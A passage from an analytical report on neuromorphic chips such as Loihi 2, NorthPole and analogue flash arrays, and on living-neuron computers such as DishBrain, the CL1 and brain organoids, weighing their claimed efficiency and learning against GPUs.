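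The model without matrix multiplication was also less accurate. It averaged 39.6% on six standard language tests, where guessing would score about 33%, while Qwen2-500M, a slightly larger transformer, averaged 51.1%. Abreu and colleagues think Qwen2's better training explains most of that gap, since a transformer trained in the same way as their own model scored 41.1%.

The Loihi system lacked the layer that turns tokens into numbers and the layer that turns numbers back into tokens. The second would need about seven more chips. The team expects adding both layers to have little effect on speed, but it would increase power use. Even without them, the 24 chips drew about 17 watts in total, compared with 11 to 13 watts for the Jetson in its most efficient runs.

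The same team had earlier estimated from measurements on one chip that the full model would use 59 millijoules per token, but the 24-chip system used 405. Communication between chips causes part of the slowdown, and while one chip works on a token, the other 23 sit idle but still draw power. The team expects further optimisation to bring actual energy use close to the estimate.

Loihi 2 is also worse at reading prompts than at writing answers. GPUs can process many tokens of a prompt at once, so they use each weight many times for every fetch from memory. With 16,000-token prompts, the H100 ran the same model about 13 times faster than Loihi 2 and used a quarter of the energy per token. This matters for AI agents, which often read long documents and code to produce short answers.

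### Hala Point

In April 2024 Intel announced Hala Point, which packs 1,152 Loihi 2 chips into a box the size of a microwave oven. It supports up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion connections and uses at most 2,600 watts. Intel said it could perform 20 quadrillion operations per second on conventional neural networks, at more than 15 trillion 8-bit operations per joule. The B200 performs 2.5 trillion operations per joule on 16-bit numbers and would perform about 5 trillion on 8-bit numbers, so Hala Point appears to be three times as efficient.

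Intel's small print shows that the test conditions were unusually favourable. The network had 14,784 layers of 2,048 neurons, and Intel removed nine-tenths of the 62 billion connections it would normally have. Only about 10% of the neurons were active at a time. The input was random noise, so the network was not doing anything useful.

With those settings, the chips could skip 99% of the operations, and Intel evidently counted many of the skipped ones in its headline figure of 20 quadrillion per second. According to Intel's specifications, Hala Point can process just over 380 trillion connections per second. At two operations per connection, that is less than a quadrillion operations per second, or about 0.3 trillion per joule at maximum power. On a network with nothing to skip, Hala Point would therefore be less than a tenth as efficient as a B200.

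Counting skipped operations is fair if the sparse network does the job as well as the full one. The main question for spiking chips is therefore whether language models can be made sparse without performing worse.

Hala Point went to Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. The laboratory's best-known work with Loihi 2 is a simulation of the fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. The simulation ran more than 100 times faster than simulations on conventional hardware, according to Sandia News' *Advancing neuromorphic computing at the Neural Exploration and Research Lab*.

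Simulating the fruit fly brain suits Loihi 2 extremely well. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) stimulated about 20 sugar-sensing neurons in the simulation. Only a few hundred neurons reacted, and more than 99% of the brain stayed silent. They found that Loihi's advantage grew as activity became sparser. The connections are also very irregular, with some neurons receiving more than 10,000 inputs and most receiving far fewer, which makes the network awkward for a GPU.

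The simulation needed only 12 chips. Other recent work with Loihi 2 is on a similar scale:

- *Solving Sparse Finite Element Problems on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2025), also from Sandia, used 32 chips to solve equations from physics and engineering.
- *The More the Merrier* (2026) describes a robot controller with about 30,000 neurons that fits on two or three chips. It takes 88 milliseconds and 78 millijoules per decision, but the researchers had not yet connected it to a robot.
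- *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) models part of a worm's nervous system on a single chip.

These projects are useful science, but none shows what 1,152 chips can do together, and none runs a workload close to that of a large AI system. Loihi 2 dates from 2021, and in July 2026 Intel's research page, *Neuromorphic Computing and Engineering, Next Wave of AI Capabilities*, still listed it and Hala Point as the latest hardware.

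### Large spiking models run on GPUs

The Loihi 2 model sends 16-bit numbers between its neurons, so it is not a spiking network in the strict sense. Researchers have built much larger language models that do use spikes, but the best-known ones run on GPUs. SpikeGPT, released in 2023 by a group that included two of the researchers behind the Loihi model, had 216 million parameters.

In September 2025, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences released SpikingBrain, two models with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters. They started from an existing transformer and trained both models on hundreds of GPUs made by the Chinese company MetaX. The models convert the signals between layers into counts of spikes, and about 69% of the values are zero.

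In SpikingBrain's most striking result, the smaller model began answering a 4-million-token prompt more than 100 times sooner than a comparable transformer. That gain came mostly from a form of attention that needs less computation, works on any GPU and does not require spikes. The team estimated the energy saving from the spikes for hardware it did not use. By the formula above, skipping 69% of the signals would cut energy use by a factor of about three at most, and less if many of the remaining values needed several spikes each.

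### NorthPole's language models

NorthPole has the best language-model results of any chip in this group. Appuswamy and colleagues tested a shortened, 3-billion-parameter version of an IBM code-writing model on 16 NorthPole cards, with weights and most other numbers stored in 4 bits. The cards produced 28,356 tokens per second across 28 users, with just under a millisecond between tokens for each user.

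IBM's headline claim is that NorthPole was 72.7 times as energy-efficient as a GPU. The advantage depends heavily on which GPU result one compares it with:

| Hardware | Users at once | Milliseconds per token | Tokens per joule | NorthPole's advantage in energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NorthPole, 16 cards | 28 | 1.0 | 42.2 | |
| H100 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.58 | 73 times |
| H100 | 16 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 9 times |
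| L4, a low-power GPU | 64 | 46 | 19.2 | 2.2 times |

The figure of 72.7 comes from an H100 serving one user, which is an inefficient way to use it. With 16 users, the H100 still produced more than 200 tokens per second for each, faster than anyone can read, and NorthPole's advantage fell to ninefold. A company that wanted the cheapest tokens and could tolerate some delay would compare NorthPole with the L4.

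Appuswamy and colleagues note two more features of the test that favour their chip. They measured the power of the NorthPole cards but used one fixed figure for each GPU, regardless of how hard it was working. The GPUs also did their arithmetic on 16-bit numbers, because the team found no suitable 4-bit software for them. But NorthPole was made with a manufacturing process several generations older than those used for the GPUs, so a modern version would probably do better.

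*A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, November 2025) describes a larger system that ran an 8-billion-parameter model on 84 cards. It served 28 users at 2.8 milliseconds per token, and the model's average score on 19 tests matched that of the 16-bit original. The whole installation drew 10 kilowatts, or about 1 joule per token. That is 119 watts per card, but a card alone uses less than 55, so the servers and cooling took more than half the power. The team gave no GPU result for the same test.

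NorthPole's main limit is memory. Each chip has 224 megabytes, of which 192 can hold the model, while a B200 has about 180 gigabytes in the memory chips beside it. A model with a trillion weights takes up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. It would fit on three B200s but would fill about 2,600 NorthPole chips, or nine racks. Those racks would produce tokens very quickly, so they might be economical with enough users, but the owner would have to buy all nine before serving the first user.

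Long texts make the problem worse because a transformer stores intermediate results for every token it has read (the KV cache), and NorthPole has to fit these into the same small memory. When DeBole and colleagues doubled the length of text from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, the number of users fell from 28 to 14, so the 84 cards can hold the cache for about 57,000 tokens in total. A single AI agent working on a large software project can easily use more than that.

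DeBole and colleagues recommend the system for small and medium-sized models, which they expect most businesses to prefer. If they are right, NorthPole could save companies money without affecting forecasts of the most capable AI, which depend on the largest models.

IBM still describes NorthPole as a research prototype, and the project's leader, Modha, appears to have left the project. In August 2026 he announced on his blog that he was running a start-up, but did not say what it would make. He also reports there that his IBM group had received more than $225 million from the US military since 2008. In *False Positives and False Negatives*, Modha (2026) writes that a mistake in a chip design wastes a year and the budget.

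### Analogue arrays

Analogue chips have run much smaller models so far. In the newest result, engineers at IBM and the memory-maker Micron attached a chip of control circuits to 3D flash memory, the kind used in phones and laptops. *3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports that the device holds about 24 million weights and performs 4.2 trillion operations per joule.

In a test on an image classifier with 11 million weights, the flash-memory chip handled only the multiplications, and an ordinary computer did the rest. On a set of pictures in ten categories, this setup was right 95.96% of the time, compared with 96.39% for the same network in software. With 100 categories the gap was wider, at 76.6% against 79.8%.

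The gap comes from noise. Engineers can set each cell only approximately to one of 16 levels, and the wires lose some voltage. The typical error in a result was about 4% of the largest possible value, roughly the precision a digital chip would get from 3-bit weights.

Converting between analogue and digital signals is the other main overhead. Each multiplication produces a current, but the rest of the system uses digital numbers. In this design, a circuit measures the current by counting how many times it fills a tiny capacitor. Each extra bit of precision doubles the count, which takes longer or requires more current. The memory cells occupy about 0.25 square millimetres, while the circuits that feed and read them occupy 5 square millimetres.

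The engineers stacked the memory to get more use out of those circuits. Each block of flash has 48 usable layers that share one set of converters, so the chip uses about 2% of its weights at a time and switches from layer to layer. At 360 nanoseconds per layer, it can process all 24 million weights in about 17 microseconds.

Narayanan and colleagues compare their chip with earlier designs:

| Chip | Weights held | Weights per mm² | Trillion operations per joule |
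|---|---|---|---|
| 3D flash, analogue (2026) | 24 million | 4.8 million | 4.2 |
| Phase-change memory, analogue (2023) | 8.5 million | 66,000 | 20 |
| Older type of flash, analogue (2022) | 76 million | 410,000 | 5.2 |
| Digital in-memory chip (2026) | 128,000 | 137,000 | 63 |

The new chip holds 4.8 million weights per square millimetre. At that density, a chip the size of NorthPole would hold nearly 4 billion weights, about ten times as many as NorthPole does. This would ease the memory problem considerably.

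The analogue prototype's energy efficiency is less impressive. The digital in-memory chip was 15 times as efficient with more precise arithmetic, although its figure excludes the energy used to reload weights, which it must do often because it can hold so few. Nvidia's headline figure for the B200 with 4-bit numbers is about 20 trillion operations per joule. GPUs rarely reach their peak efficiency when generating text for a few users, so an analogue chip could still use less energy for that task, but the prototype does not show that it would.

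Most research on running language models on analogue hardware is still about coping with noise. IBM researchers have run ALBERT, a 2019 language model with about 12 million parameters, on an analogue chip. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) cites their paper, *Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip*. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (2026) presents a way to prepare a model for noisy hardware without retraining all of it.

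Attention is particularly hard to run on analogue flash arrays because the KV cache grows with every token, and flash is slow to write and wears out. The weights of a finished model never change, so they can be written into flash once. Narayanan and colleagues therefore propose using analogue arrays only for the fixed weights and keeping the cache in ordinary memory. A practical machine would be a hybrid, and its energy use would depend partly on the ordinary memory.

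### Training

All the language models described here were trained on GPUs or similar accelerators. IBM trained its 3-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens at 16-bit precision before transferring it to NorthPole. Even adapting the already trained 8-billion-parameter model to 4-bit weights took two weeks on eight H100s.

Training is harder for these chips because it changes each weight by tiny amounts, many thousands of times. An analogue cell with 16 levels cannot store a change of a thousandth of its range. NorthPole has too little memory for the extra numbers that training needs. Loihi 2 can strengthen or weaken its connections according to the timing of pulses, using rules modelled on the brain, but nobody has trained a competitive language model that way. Researchers have used backpropagation, the usual training method, on Intel's first Loihi chip to train a small network that recognises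 handwritten digits.

A cheaper chip for running finished models could also lower the cost of some training, which makes it relevant to a forecast based on training compute. Developers now train models partly by having them attempt problems many times and rewarding the successful attempts, and generating those attempts is the same work as answering users. The developer would have to copy the updated weights to the chip after each round, which is easy for NorthPole's digital memory and slow for flash.

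### The case for neuromorphic hardware

Intel argues that AI's demand for computing is growing too fast for chip-makers to meet by improving current designs, and that the brain, which runs on 20 watts, suggests a better design exists. Intel's engineers also stress that Loihi 2 does not need to process data in batches, which helps with tasks such as processing live video, where results are needed too soon to wait for more data.

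Intel's most ambitious hope is for language models that learn continuously, so developers would not have to retrain them from scratch. Intel estimates this could save gigawatt-hours of energy, though at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a gigawatt-hour costs only $80,000. The savings in chips and time would be worth far more, but nobody has shown that a large language model can learn this way on Loihi 2 without losing what it already knows.

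Abreu and colleagues make a more immediate case based on reasoning models, which have to generate thousands of tokens one after another before they answer. GPUs are least efficient at this when they serve few users. On Loihi 2, a model with a fixed-size memory uses the same energy for its last token as for its first. NorthPole's speed would also help here, particularly if an agent had to finish one long chain of steps before starting the next.

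### What accelerators have already adopted

The main objection to spiking chips is that the most successful AI models offer few calculations to skip. In a typical transformer, nearly every neuron outputs a nonzero value for every token. The model on Loihi 2 had 35% of its weights at zero, which by the formula removes about a third of the additions, compared with 99% in Hala Point's test.

Skipping zero weights also takes memory, because the chip has to record which weights are left. Abreu and colleagues calculate that storing only the nonzero weights of one of their matrices would take about 7.5 times as much memory as storing all of them, because each weight takes up so little memory compared with the record of its position.

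Developers might be able to train much sparser models. They designed today's models to run well on GPUs, which may partly explain why the models aren't sparser. But GPUs already handle one kind of sparsity well. Many large models are now mixtures of experts, which divide most of their weights into blocks and use only a few blocks for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses about 5 billion of its 117 billion parameters per token, or 4%. The GPU skips the unused blocks and does dense arithmetic within the others.

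Accelerators have also moved toward lower precision and on-chip memory. Loihi 2 uses 8-bit weights and NorthPole can use 4-bit ones, and the B200 also does 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia now offers the Groq 3 LPX, an accelerator for running trained models, which Narayanan and colleagues cite as part of a wider trend. It builds on technology from Groq, whose first chip kept a model's weights in 230 megabytes of on-chip memory, nearly the same amount as NorthPole has.

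Accelerator designers did not necessarily get these ideas from neuromorphic research. Low precision and nearby memory are obvious ways to save energy, and several groups developed them independently. IBM's group also moved towards conventional designs when it dropped the spikes used in its earlier TrueNorth chip from NorthPole.

Whoever had the ideas first, once the ideas are in accelerators their benefits show up in operations per dollar or in the gain from better algorithms, so a separate allowance for neuromorphic chips would count them twice. Analogue memory is the most likely exception, because a GPU-maker cannot copy it just by rearranging digital circuits. To justify its own allowance, it would have to run a language model with billions of weights and use clearly less energy than the accelerators then on sale, even after counting the energy used by its converters and ordinary memory.

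## Living neurons as computers: DishBrain, the CL1 and brain organoids

Neuromorphic chips imitate some features of neurons in silicon. A few companies and universities use living neurons instead, which they grow in the laboratory and connect to ordinary computers. Researchers have tried this for more than 20 years. In 2004, Thomas DeMarse of the University of Florida trained a culture of 25,000 rat neurons to pilot a fighter jet in a simulator, according to *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud* (Buntz, 2026). Many experiments now use human cells, and customers can rent time on the cells over the internet.

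### How researchers grow and connect the cells

Cortical Labs, an Australian company, grows neurons from a small sample of an adult donor's skin or blood. Technicians turn some of the cells into stem cells, which can keep multiplying, and then turn the stem cells into neurons. They spread the neurons in a thin layer over a chip covered with electrodes, where they grow branches and connect to one another. Brett Kagan, the company's chief scientific officer, says in Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* that one sample can supply neurons indefinitely.

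The Swiss company FinalSpark and a group at Indiana University grow three-dimensional brain organoids instead. Organoids resemble early brain tissue more closely than a flat layer of neurons does, but they can take a year to mature, according to the report *Biocomputing* (Spichak, 2026).

When a neuron fires, it produces a small electrical pulse, or spike, which a nearby electrode can detect. An electrode can also deliver a pulse, which makes the neurons around it more likely to fire. Engineers decide what the pulses mean. For example, they might use one electrode to signal that a ball is high on the screen, and count the spikes somewhere else to decide whether to move a paddle up.

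The cells don't favor good moves over bad ones on their own, so the researchers add feedback. In Cortical Labs' method, the cells receive a short, regular burst of pulses after a success and several seconds of random pulses after a failure. The idea comes from the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, which holds that living systems act to make what they sense more predictable.

Cognitive Wonderland's *Did Brain Cells on a Chip Really Learn to Play Doom?*, a sceptical review of the company's work, offers a simpler explanation. Connections between neurons strengthen when the same patterns of activity recur. Random pulses disrupt those patterns and regular pulses reinforce them, so patterns that lead to success tend to last.

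### DishBrain and Pong

The best-known experiment, reported in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022), used a simplified version of Pong, in which the player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. Each chip in the system, called DishBrain, held about 800,000 mouse cells or a million human ones.

Eight electrodes signaled the ball's position to the cells. The active electrode indicated the ball's height relative to the paddle, and the pulse rate, from 4 to 40 a second, indicated how far away it was. The software compared activity in two sets of "motor" regions and moved the paddle up or down accordingly. After a hit, all eight electrodes delivered the same regular pulses for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the cells received random pulses for four seconds.

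The team compared the first 5 minutes of each 20-minute session with the last 15. The controls were chips that held only nutrient liquid, a simulated paddle that moved at random, and cultures that controlled the paddle but received no information about the ball. Across 399 sessions, only the cultures that played the full game improved. The human cultures started worse than most of the controls, so part of their improvement was recovery from a bad start, but they finished ahead of every control group.

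In a second experiment, the team changed the feedback. Cultures that received no stimulation after a miss did not improve significantly, and neither did cultures whose game carried on after a miss. Information about the ball was therefore not enough to improve their play, and the random pulses seemed to matter.

The improvement was real in the statistical sense but very small. Cognitive Wonderland gives approximate figures from the published results:

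| Measure | Before learning or by chance | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| Hits per rally | 0.7 to 0.9 | 1.0 to 1.1 |
| Rallies in which the paddle missed the first ball | 50% to 55% | 48% to 50% |
| Rallies of at least three hits | 4% to 10% | 10% to 12% |

If the paddle returns each ball with probability h, the average number of hits per rally is:

hits per rally = h / (1 − h)

The cultures' average rose from 0.8 hits to 1.05, which means they learned to return 51% of balls instead of 44%. Cognitive Wonderland points out that following the single rule of moving the paddle towards the ball would probably have given perfect play.

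The cultures also seemed to lose what they had learned between sessions. Kagan and colleagues found no reliable improvement from one day to the next. They attributed this partly to using cells from the cortex, a part of the brain that does not specialise in long-term memory.

### The dispute over DishBrain

The paper concluded that a layer of neurons could show "intelligent and sentient behavior". Thirty neuroscientists objected in the same journal, arguing in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023) that other scientists had good reason to react badly to this claim.

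Kagan's team had defined sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, which is much weaker than the usual meaning of being able to feel. In *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied that their definition followed recent work in theoretical biology and that researchers have proposed at least 71 definitions of intelligence. They acknowledged leaving out some relevant earlier work and suggested that future papers include glossaries. A scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre (2022) described the results more modestly, as "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses".

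For a forecaster, it matters more whether the cells learned at all. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions differed both in the stimulation delivered and in whether the feedback depended on play. Electrical pulses change how neurons fire, so some of the improvement could be a side effect of the pulses. The researchers suggest testing this with stimulation unrelated to the game. If cultures improved just as much with random bursts at arbitrary times, they would not be learning from their mistakes.

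Other researchers have since connected a hydrogel, a lifeless, water-rich material, to Pong through electrodes, and its play also improved. Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues cite this experiment in *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*. The DishBrain team tested non-neural cells, which did not improve, but the hydrogel result means that better play alone is weak evidence of the kind of learning that brains do.

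### Seventy rallies against software

Supporters of biological computing often argue that neurons learn from less experience than AI does. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing DishBrain with three standard reinforcement-learning programs, which learn by trial and error from rewards.

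A culture played about 70 rallies in a 20-minute session, so the team trained each program for 70 rallies and repeated this from 150 random starting points. The human and mouse cultures averaged more hits per rally than any of the programs. They also improved significantly on that measure during the session, while the programs did not.

The programs overtook the cultures after much longer training, over tens of thousands of games. At a culture's pace, 10,000 rallies would take 48 hours. Software can play a simulated game much faster and keep everything it has learned. A culture starts again each session, so more sessions would not obviously help it.

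The comparison was also harder on the programs than the equal number of rallies suggests. The team gave them information about the game in three different forms:

- An image of 1,600 pixels, which a program had to learn to interpret from nothing.
- The changes in the positions of the ball and paddle since the previous frame. These show how both are moving, but not whether the ball is above or below the paddle.
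- The position of the ball, without the position of the paddle.

The cultures received the ball's position relative to the paddle, which is exactly what a player needs to choose a move. A fairer comparison would have been with a very simple program given the same eight inputs. The experiment shows that 70 rallies are too few for these three programs, but it doesn't establish that neurons generally learn from less data.

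To do the work of a language model, living neurons would need to learn from very little data, because data reaches them slowly. If each pulse carried one bit, DishBrain's eight input electrodes could deliver at most 320 bits a second. At 16 bits per word or word fragment, delivering the 300 billion that GPT-3 trained on would take about 475 years. More electrodes would shorten this, but signals to neurons will always be slower than signals inside a chip.

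### What played Doom

In February 2026 Cortical Labs released a video of about 200,000 human neurons playing Doom, a 1993 shooting game. The neurons were in a CL1, the company's commercial biological computer. Sean Cole, an independent researcher, built the demonstration in about a week during a hackathon.

The cells played, "although not very well", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A Clump of Human Brain Cells on a Computer Chip*. The character wandered through corridors, fired at some enemies and often died. Alon Loeffler of Cortical Labs said the cells played "a lot like a beginner" (Buntz 2026, *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*). Neither Cole nor the company has published scores that would show more exactly how well the cells played.

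Doom is far too complicated to describe with a few electrodes, so Cole put a learning system on ordinary computers between the game and the cells. Cole, in *doom-neuron*, the project's public code and documentation, describes how it works:

1. An encoder, which is a small artificial neural network, reads the screen and the distances to nearby walls. It chooses which electrodes to use and how strong and frequent the pulses should be.
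2. The CL1 delivers those pulses to the cells and counts the spikes that follow.
3. A decoder calculates weighted sums of the spike counts and uses them to choose an action.
4. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the encoder to earn more reward, and by default it adjusts the decoder too. The system also sends the cells positive or negative feedback.

The encoder therefore learned to play the game through the cells. According to Cognitive Wonderland, the encoder had eight channels into the culture, and the decoder read seven areas, one for each action. The encoder could in principle treat the culture as an unreliable game controller and learn which of eight buttons usually triggers a given action.

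Cole anticipated this objection. His software can replace the cells' spikes with random numbers or zeros, and he reports that the system learned nothing with either, though he gives no scores. The project's documentation on Mintlify calls such controls critical for showing that the neurons are responsible for the learning.

These controls can't show that, because they cut the only connection between the encoder and the game. The system would fail whether or not the cells had learned anything. If Cole had replaced the cells with eight copper wires, the system would also have learned with the wires connected and failed with them cut.

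Buntz ran the software without any living cells and got this pattern. He counted how often an attempt scored above −600, where the minimum was −1,000:

| Test | Living cells | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cole, normal play | Yes | Learned; no scores |
| Cole, random or zero spikes | Signals discarded | No learning; no scores |
| Buntz, signal intact | None | 27% of attempts above −600 |
| Buntz, random signal | None | 7% |
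| Buntz, no signal | None | 8% |

The figures come from 451 attempts on an H100 and varied widely between starting points. The character never killed an enemy in any attempt. Buntz takes the gap as a sign that the system is more than software imitating biology, though he acknowledges that his test cannot show whether living neurons learn. But his system had no cells, so the gap shows that software alone can pass this test.

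Cole's better evidence is that the score kept improving after he froze the encoder, so something else must have been learning. It could have been the cells, or it could have been the decoder, which keeps learning by default. Cole does not say whether he froze the decoder too, and he warns in his notes that a more complex version of it tends to start making the decisions itself. The decoder in the video was the simple version, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

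Scientific American reports that the combined system outperformed the algorithm on its own, but gives no scores and does not explain how the algorithm was connected to the game. If "on its own" meant setting the spikes to zero, this is the same flawed control. Cognitive Wonderland found no test in which the algorithm controlled the seven actions directly, and suspects it would have played better that way. Until somebody publishes that comparison, with equal practice for both systems, nobody can tell whether the neurons improved performance or made it worse.

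### Reservoir computing and Brainoware

Guo's laboratory at Indiana University takes an approach that does not require neurons to learn a game. In reservoir computing, engineers send a signal into a tangled network that they do not try to control. The network transforms the signal in complicated ways, and a simple digital layer learns to read the result:

output = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

Each r is the response of one part of the network, and each w is a weight. Engineers train only the weights, which is quick because the calculation is just a weighted sum.

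Suppose the system should respond only when exactly one of two signals, a and b, is on. No weighted sum of a and b can do this, because if each signal alone produces a response, both together produce a bigger one. But if a neuron in the reservoir fires only when both are on, the digital layer receives a third number, a × b. It can then calculate a + b − 2ab, which is 1 when exactly one signal is on and 0 otherwise. Activity in the reservoir also takes time to fade, so the digital layer can use information about recent signals.

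Brainoware, which Guo's team described in 2023, uses a human brain organoid as the reservoir. Tozer (2024) reported in *‘Biocomputer’ combines brain tissue with silicon hardware* that it could recognise voices. The task was to tell from short recordings which of eight people was speaking, so guessing would be right about 12% of the time.

The system relied heavily on ordinary computers. Guo explains that silicon hardware handles the input and output, and that the team trained the output layer to interpret the organoid's activity. The organoid turned each recording into a pattern of spikes, and the digital output layer learned to identify the speaker from that pattern.

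*Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms*, a review of the technology, reports that accuracy rose from about 51% to 78% with training. Guo's team calls this unsupervised learning, meaning that repeated stimulation changed the organoid without anyone giving it the right answers. The organoid's learning therefore accounts for at most 27 percentage points of the final accuracy. The initial 51% required only a network of neurons that responded differently to different voices and a trained digital layer.

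Other materials also do this task well. *In-Situ Optimization of an Optoelectronic Reservoir Computer with Digital Delayed Feedback* describes a 50-node reservoir, made from optical and electronic parts, that had a 6.5% error rate when identifying which of nine speakers said a Japanese vowel. The comparison is rough because the two tests may have used different recordings. Still, living tissue has no obvious advantage here, and it needs a supply of nutrients that the non-living reservoir doesn't.

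### Teaching an organoid to balance a pole

The most careful evidence that living neurons can learn a task comes from Robbins and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Cruz. They connected organoids grown from mouse stem cells to a simulation of a pole balanced on a cart. The task was to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right.

The researchers first stimulated individual neurons to map which ones affected which others. They chose two neurons to receive the angle of the pole, two to control the cart, and 5 to 12 others for training. Each attempt ended when the pole tilted more than 16 degrees. If recent attempts had gone worse than earlier ones, the system then stimulated some of the training neurons.

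This design avoids one of DishBrain's problems, because the training pulses came only between attempts and could not directly steer the cart. It also has a better control. A reinforcement-learning program chose which training neurons to stimulate based on what had helped before, while in the control condition the choice was random.

UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026) reports that the organoids reached the standard for success in 46% of cases with the program's coaching and 4.5% with random stimulation. The team's 2024 preprint reported 22.8% and 4.4%, so it is more certain that there is an effect than how large it is. The program did some of the learning by working out which neurons to stimulate, but the change that improved the balancing took place in the tissue.

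The organoids trained for 15 minutes, but after a 45-minute rest their performance had returned to its starting level. David Haussler, one of the study's leaders, thinks longer-lasting memory may require organoids with several brain regions.

### Units, prices and power

Two companies sell access to living neurons. The FinalSpark figures below come from 2024.

| | Cortical Labs CL1 | FinalSpark Neuroplatform |
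|---|---|---|
| Form of the tissue | Flat culture | Organoids 0.5 mm wide |
| Neurons | About 800,000 per unit | About 10,000 per organoid |
| Electrodes | 8 input channels used for Doom | 8 per organoid |
| Life of the cells | Up to six months | About 100 days on average |
| Price | About $35,000 per unit | $500 a month for remote access |

HotHardware's *A Petri Dish Of Human Brain Neurons* gives the CL1's price, and Scientific American's *These Living Computers Are Made from Human Neurons* describes FinalSpark's system in detail. FinalSpark had 2,000 to 3,000 organoids at its facility, containing at most about 30 million neurons in total.

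Cortical Labs says a rack of 20 CL1s draws about 0.6 kilowatts, according to DataCentreNews UK's *Cortical Labs CL1 commercial milestone after AUD $245k grant* (2026). That is about 30 watts per unit, presumably including the built-in life support. The figure excludes the computer that runs the learning software and the laboratory that grows the cells.

Almost none of that power goes to the neurons. The brain has about 86 billion neurons and uses 20 watts, so at the same rate 800,000 neurons would use about 0.2 milliwatts. The CL1 uses about 160,000 times as much, mainly to keep the cells alive and communicate with them. Larger units could share some of the equipment for this, but customers can infer very little about a CL1's power use from the brain's efficiency.

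The company has a small data centre in Melbourne with 120 units. Together they would draw 3.6 kilowatts, about as much as two B200 accelerators and their share of a data centre's other equipment. It is building a second data centre in Singapore with the operator DayOne. Bloomberg Law's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) describes the technology as "years or decades away from challenging mainstream technology".

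### Matching the brain's neuron count

Each CL1 has 800,000 neurons, so matching the number in one human brain would take about 107,500 CL1s. At today's price they would cost $3.8 billion, about as much as 75,000 B200s and the electricity to run them. The CL1s would draw 3.2 megawatts. Since the cells live for six months at most, technicians would have to replace nearly 600 cultures a day.

This collection would not have a brain's abilities. The Melbourne data centre can already hold 96 million neurons, more than the roughly 70 million in a mouse's brain, but it can't do anything close to what a mouse does. A mouse's neurons form one connected system with specialised regions, which develops in a body and learns from its senses. The neurons in a CL1 connect only to others in the same dish, and the electrodes would carry very little information between dishes.

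What a network can do depends on the strengths of its connections as well as their number. A network with 175 billion random weights would be the same size as GPT-3, but it couldn't write a sentence. GPT-3's abilities come from the training that set its weights, and nobody knows how to train a large network of living neurons.

### What the field's leaders hope for

Kagan and colleagues wrote in 2022 that general intelligence made from living neurons might arrive before artificial general intelligence, because biological systems are inherently efficient. Kagan also argues that neurons are more complex than transistors, because a transistor is either on or off, while a neuron can hold at least three interacting states at once.

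Some research supports this. Robbins and colleagues cite work in which an artificial network needed more than five layers to imitate one biological neuron well. If each neuron does that much, a small culture could contain a lot of computing power. But engineers can use only the part they can control, and so far that has produced only a slight improvement at Pong. Kagan is careful about comparing biological computing with silicon. He told Scientific American that a pocket calculator will always beat him at long division, and called biological computing "a new tool in the intelligence toolbox".

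Thomas Hartung of Johns Hopkins University and his team coined the term "organoid intelligence" for this kind of research. According to the review *Opportunities and Challenges of Brain-on-a-Chip Interfaces*, the field's supporters hope for systems that make decisions faster, learn continuously and use little energy. Hartung sounded more cautious in 2026, when he told Spichak that a biocomputer might need several years of training, as people do, which would limit its uses. He thinks the research could help engineers design better neuromorphic chips, in which case AI would benefit through silicon chips.

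Fred Jordan, a founder of FinalSpark, is more optimistic and predicts that in ten years biocomputers will be "way more useful than quantum computers today". That is a low standard, because today's quantum computers have little practical use. FinalSpark aims to run AI on 100,000 times less energy, but it has not shown an organoid doing any task that a language model does.

### Why living tissue is hard to scale

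Most organoids have no blood vessels, so oxygen has to seep in from the surface, and cells in the middle of a large organoid die. Larger organoids are also harder to record from, because flat electrodes reach only the neurons near the surface, and an organoid ten times as wide has a thousand times the volume but only a hundred times the surface area. *Engineering brain organoids for functional validation and translational applications*, a 2026 review, covers efforts to add blood vessels and to standardise how laboratories grow the tissue.

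Standardisation matters because no two cultures are alike. Khajehnejad and colleagues found that neurons settled in different places on each chip and different groups became active. In the original Pong study, cultures with much more activity in one motor region than the other could not beat the controls. A supplier of living neurons therefore has to test every culture, whereas a chip-maker can test a design once and then produce millions of nearly identical copies.

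Copying what a culture has learned may be an even bigger obstacle. Developers can copy a trained language model's weights to thousands of accelerators at almost no cost. A culture stores what it has learned in its physical connections, and nobody can read them all and rebuild them in another dish. Each culture therefore has to be trained separately, in real time, and what it has learned is lost when it dies. If training takes years, as Hartung says it could, today's cultures would die before it was finished.

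Jordan considers training the main problem. Developers can set each weight in an artificial network exactly, and it stays at that value. Neurons keep firing and changing even when nobody is using them, and researchers do not yet know which pulses will produce a particular lasting change.

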